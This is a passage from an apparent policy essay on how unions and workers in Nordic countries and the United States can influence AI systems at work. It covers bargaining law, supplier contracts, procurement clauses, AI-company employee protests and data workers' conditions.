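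The law helps explain why unions seldom have both power and early involvement in AI decisions. A union may strike for limits on monitoring or for severance pay, but not for permissive subjects, which employers may lawfully refuse to bargain over. Kaiser and its unions classified their joint committees as permissive. A strong union can therefore fight for protection from a system, but it often needs the employer's goodwill to help choose one. No ruling settles whether decisions about AI are permissive subjects, but striking for a seat on the purchasing committee carries a legal risk that striking for severance pay does not.

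Nordic unions already take part in early discussions, so they can save their bargaining power for other demands, although most have not used it to negotiate over software. American dockworkers and actors had to risk their wages to win limits on AI that many Nordic workers might envy.

Few other American workers could follow either route. Call centre agents are easy to replace and their work is easy to move, so a strike by them would put less pressure on management than a strike at a port. Most unions also lack a partnership like Kaiser's, which took nearly thirty years and several crises to build.

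Kochan and colleagues suggest that non-union employers could adapt the Kaiser model, but doubt whether staff without a union could make their views count. The federal ban on employer-dominated committees is another obstacle. Kaiser avoids it because its workers have independent unions.

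## Whether workplace rights can reach AI built by outside suppliers

Kaiser's unions can negotiate with Kaiser, which chooses its own AI tools, but neither they nor a Swedish nurses' union can bargain with the company that wrote the software or the company, often American, that trained the underlying model. According to Cox and Oosterwijk, most algorithmic management tools come from settings where developers do not consider co-determination. If suppliers have already made the important choices, Nordic workers' strong rights at their own employer might give them little more influence over the AI itself than American workers have.

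### Who controls what

Call-scoring software can involve three companies: the developer of a general-purpose model, a supplier that builds a product on top of it, and the call centre that buys the product.

The developer chooses the model's training data and which answers the training rewards. Whether the model rates an agent as sounding helpful depends partly on that training, which the call centre cannot inspect or change.

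The supplier writes the instructions that define a good call for the model. It decides whether to analyse the agent's tone of voice as well as the words, and it designs the screens managers see. A supplier with hundreds of customers will usually want them all on the same version.

The call centre controls whatever settings the supplier lets it change. It might be able to switch off tone analysis, give solved problems more weight than short calls, or hide individual scores from supervisors. It also decides what happens after a low score, such as coaching or a warning.

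Updates can undo some of these choices. Model developers regularly retire old versions, which forces suppliers to move their products to new ones. The same call might score 82 in May and 74 in June, although neither the agent nor the settings have changed. If the update is automatic, a Swedish employer may not have made a decision that triggers its duty to negotiate, so the union may have to ask for talks after the new version has started scoring calls.

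Some interruptions are beyond even the developer's control. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that year to comply with American export controls. An employer whose software depended on those models would have had to switch to others or stop using the software, with little time to consult anyone.

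A supplier may also treat its scoring rule as a trade secret and use the contract to forbid customers from sharing technical documents. A Norwegian technology representative is entitled to see a program's documentation, but the employer cannot share documents it never received. The EU's AI Act should help a little once its rules for high-risk systems at work apply in December 2027. Suppliers will then have to give employers instructions that cover a system's accuracy, its limits and how people should oversee it, though they will have no such duty to unions.

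| Decision | Who usually makes it | What a strong union at the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| How to train the underlying model | Model developer | Very little, except press for a different product |
| What counts as a good call | Supplier | Ask for changes before the purchase |
| What data to collect | Employer, within the supplier's options | Negotiate over what to switch off |
| Who sees the scores, and what follows from them | Employer | Negotiate written limits |
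| When to introduce a new version | Model developer and supplier | Ask for notice and a trial period in the supply contract |
| Whether to stop using the software | Employer | Demand talks |

### What a union can still affect

A union has most influence over the supplier before the employer signs the contract, because the supplier still wants the sale. The union could ask the employer to insist on a written explanation of each score, 60 days' notice of updates, and the right to leave the contract if an update makes the scores less accurate. The contract could also let the employer show the supplier's documentation to the union's expert in confidence.

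Public employers have written terms of this kind. Amsterdam drew up standard conditions that require suppliers to explain how their algorithmic systems work and let the city check them. The European Union's model clauses for buying AI developed from these conditions. In the United States, San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have joined. The coalition offers them a standard supplier agreement and a fact sheet on which suppliers describe how they trained and tested a system.

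These terms mainly protect residents and the agencies, and public officials rather than unions took the lead in writing them. Clear cases of a union getting its own conditions into an AI supplier's contract are hard to find. Nordic unions have the right to raise such conditions in time, but the recent case studies suggest that their representatives often hear about a system too late.

Unions have had more success limiting what data employers collect and how they use AI, because employers can agree to these limits without the supplier's help. In 2024, workers who provide Google's help service through the contractor Accenture won a contract that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. The employer can comply by leaving such software off, so the supplier does not have to redesign it.

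Limits on automated management may be fairly common in American union contracts. Equitable Growth (2026) surveyed union members, and about 38% reported at least one contract provision on automated management and surveillance. The most common provisions required employers to notify workers about these tools. The rarest gave workers access to the data the tools collected, which they would need to challenge a supplier's scoring. The 38% figure depends on how well members know their contracts, and a provision can count without mentioning AI.

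Withdrawing a system after its launch is possible but expensive. In November 2024 the Swedish region of Västra Götaland introduced Millennium, a patient-record system from the American company Oracle, and paused it within days after staff reported risks to patients. By then the region had spent years preparing for it. Although Millennium is not primarily an AI product, the case shows that staff can help to stop a large American system already in use.

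### What employees of AI companies have achieved

Employees of AI developers are much better placed to influence their companies' decisions, which a call-centre union cannot do. Their best-known success came in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it dropped that pledge in 2025.

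A similar protest in 2026, in which around 1,000 employees signed a letter, did not stop Google's deal to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management defended the deal, and that some staff did not know about it because the company had never clearly announced it. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened the workforce and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organise.

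OpenAI's own Pentagon deal had a different outcome. Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company would renegotiate parts of the deal. The employees may have contributed to this, but the boycott also gave OpenAI a good reason to reconsider.

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers can influence their employers because their skills are scarce. That is plausible for researchers whom rival companies would readily hire, but their threat to leave is weaker when those rivals have signed similar contracts, as OpenAI and xAI had before Google did. Threatening to leave also does little for staff whom the company is already trying to replace. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition from 4,500 Google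 workers asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

Few of these employees have a union that can negotiate for them. Only 3.7% of workers in American computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union. Members of the Alphabet Workers Union at Google can campaign together, but for most of them the company has no duty to bargain.

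Other protests have been about the right to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to be more transparent and to accept criticism, as The Spokesman-Review reported. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at the company, resigned in October 2026 over its military contracts. Liguori also disclosed a contract term that placed a lifelong ban on researchers disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is now preparing to change that term. This is a real gain for employees, but it affects what they may say about the technology rather than what the company does with it.

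### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not use the letter to ask for more influence at work. It had 1,134 signatures on the day of its release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,171.

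The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. As Nolan points out, they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also did not ask for a staff vote or a role in decisions about releasing models. The letter is not a case of workers winning influence over management, since some of the most powerful managers signed it.

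Still, the letter helps explain why influence inside a single company may not be enough. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A union at one AI developer would face much the same problem as a union at one call centre, because any gains it won could put its employer at a disadvantage against competitors.

### A union campaign at Google DeepMind in London

The most advanced attempt to win bargaining rights over AI development is in London, under British law. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted at Google DeepMind backed a request for union recognition, according to Fortune (2026). Staff and management discussed voluntary recognition but did not reach an agreement. On 12 November, the CWU and Unite applied for a ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides recognition claims.

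Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a *WIRED* report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Steinhorn puts it at 1,200 and expects a vote soon. A union official accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

Organisers want the right to refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on certain projects, such as technology for automated killing or surveillance. Management says that staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays. British law supports management's position, because a union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on bargaining over only pay, hours and holidays. The company could agree to discuss more, and might do so for fear of losing researchers. But winning the ballot would not by itself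 give staff a say over what Google's models do. American law would likewise leave that decision to management as a matter of product design.

British law has recently made it easier to organise. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google is admitting recruiters from another union, Prospect, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### Data workers

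For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Many rated search results or chatbot answers for Google through contractors. Their median pay was $15 an hour.

Only 14% said their employer had made completely clear what standards they had to meet. For 69%, each task came with an average estimated time, and more than half of this group thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described the job as feeling "like a factory worker for knowledge". Nearly a third of all respondents had been suspended.

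The union tested the questionnaire on its own members and circulated it on social media and through workers' networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. The survey's figures measure clarity and time pressure, not whether anyone acts on workers' suggestions. But its examples suggest that the client sets the rules. Google used to encourage raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who thought the new rule would make the model less accurate still had to follow it or risk losing the work.

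Bargaining is difficult because the client is seldom the employer. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, one of which, GlobalLogic, used at least seven subcontractors. A union at a subcontractor can demand better pay, but it has no right to negotiate with Google over the rating guidelines. Organised workers have nonetheless made gains. Google's search raters won a rise in 2023 that took some from $10 to $14 an hour, and the Accenture workers' contract also guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs, but neither gain gave workers a say over how a model learns.

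Research from elsewhere offers little sign that data workers have more influence. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) finds that annotators generally have little control over the annotation process, and tests workshops where they help shape it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, reports that several company teams have tried new pay structures and better communication between engineers and annotators. A December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) asked about working conditions, graphic content and ties to large technology companies, but influence over the work was not a main topic.

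Data workers in different countries may do similar tasks for the same client, so a client may respond to a union in one country by moving the work to another. A new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect data workers' campaigns across borders (Dachwitz, 2026, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*). It became public only in December 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

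### Whether Nordic developers have more say

Nordic software developers have more formal influence than American developers, because the duty to negotiate can cover a change of product and employees can have seats on the board.

Many technology companies have no collective agreement, however. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, signed one in 2023 only after unions threatened to strike, and Spotify declined to sign one that year. In Sweden, a union without a collective agreement also cannot claim board seats.

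There is no good evidence on whether these rights have changed an AI product. The recent Nordic case studies cover employers that use algorithmic systems, not the companies that develop them. Researchers could usefully compare similar Swedish and American companies to see whether any of their developers had stopped or altered a product. Until someone does that, the claim that Nordic developers have more influence is a reasonable guess based on the law.

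### Convergence or buying together

One conclusion is that outside suppliers make the Nordic and American labour systems more alike. If a call centre in Malmö and another in Ohio buy the same software, both use the same American model to evaluate their employees, and neither group helped to train it. Researchers cited by Elmqvist and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far communities can control general-purpose models. More co-determination in Malmö would not raise that limit.

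The American and Nordic systems are converging only in part. Workers in both increasingly lack a say in how suppliers build AI, but employers in the two systems still differ in how they use it. The agents in Malmö, for example, may still be able to keep tone of voice out of the scores and prevent managers from using the scores for discipline. These choices probably affect their working day more than the choice of model does.

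The other conclusion is that buyers acting together could influence the product itself. In its deal with the Pentagon, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which shows what a large enough customer can obtain. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, but a group of hospitals could use the same kind of bargaining power to demand explanations or limits on data.

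The Nordic countries are well placed to try this. Industry-wide agreements already bring unions and employers' associations together, and municipalities and regions often buy through joint purchasing bodies. If every Swedish region required scheduling software to show the reasons for its assignments, a supplier would have to comply or give up most of the country's hospitals. Manufacturers have already changed computer screens sold worldwide to earn a label from the Swedish confederation TCO, which is an encouraging precedent.

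Shared conditions for suppliers face several obstacles. The four countries have about 28 million people, so a large American developer could ignore them, though a specialised supplier might not. European procurement rules require conditions to relate to what the buyer is purchasing, and competition law limits how far private companies can coordinate. The conditions also become outdated, and somebody has to check that suppliers keep to them.

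Joint buying is therefore more likely to change the products built on general-purpose models than the models themselves. Elmqvist and colleagues discuss proposals to organise participation in this middle layer, with systems for particular fields of work. Nordic hospitals could, for instance, pay for a shared scheduling system that nurses help to design, and replace the underlying model when a better one appears. They would need to fund the system for years, which UTOPIA's partner could not do.

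American public employers could do much the same without any change in labour law, and they could start with the GovAI Coalition. But in most cases they would not have to ask their workers what to demand from the supplier.
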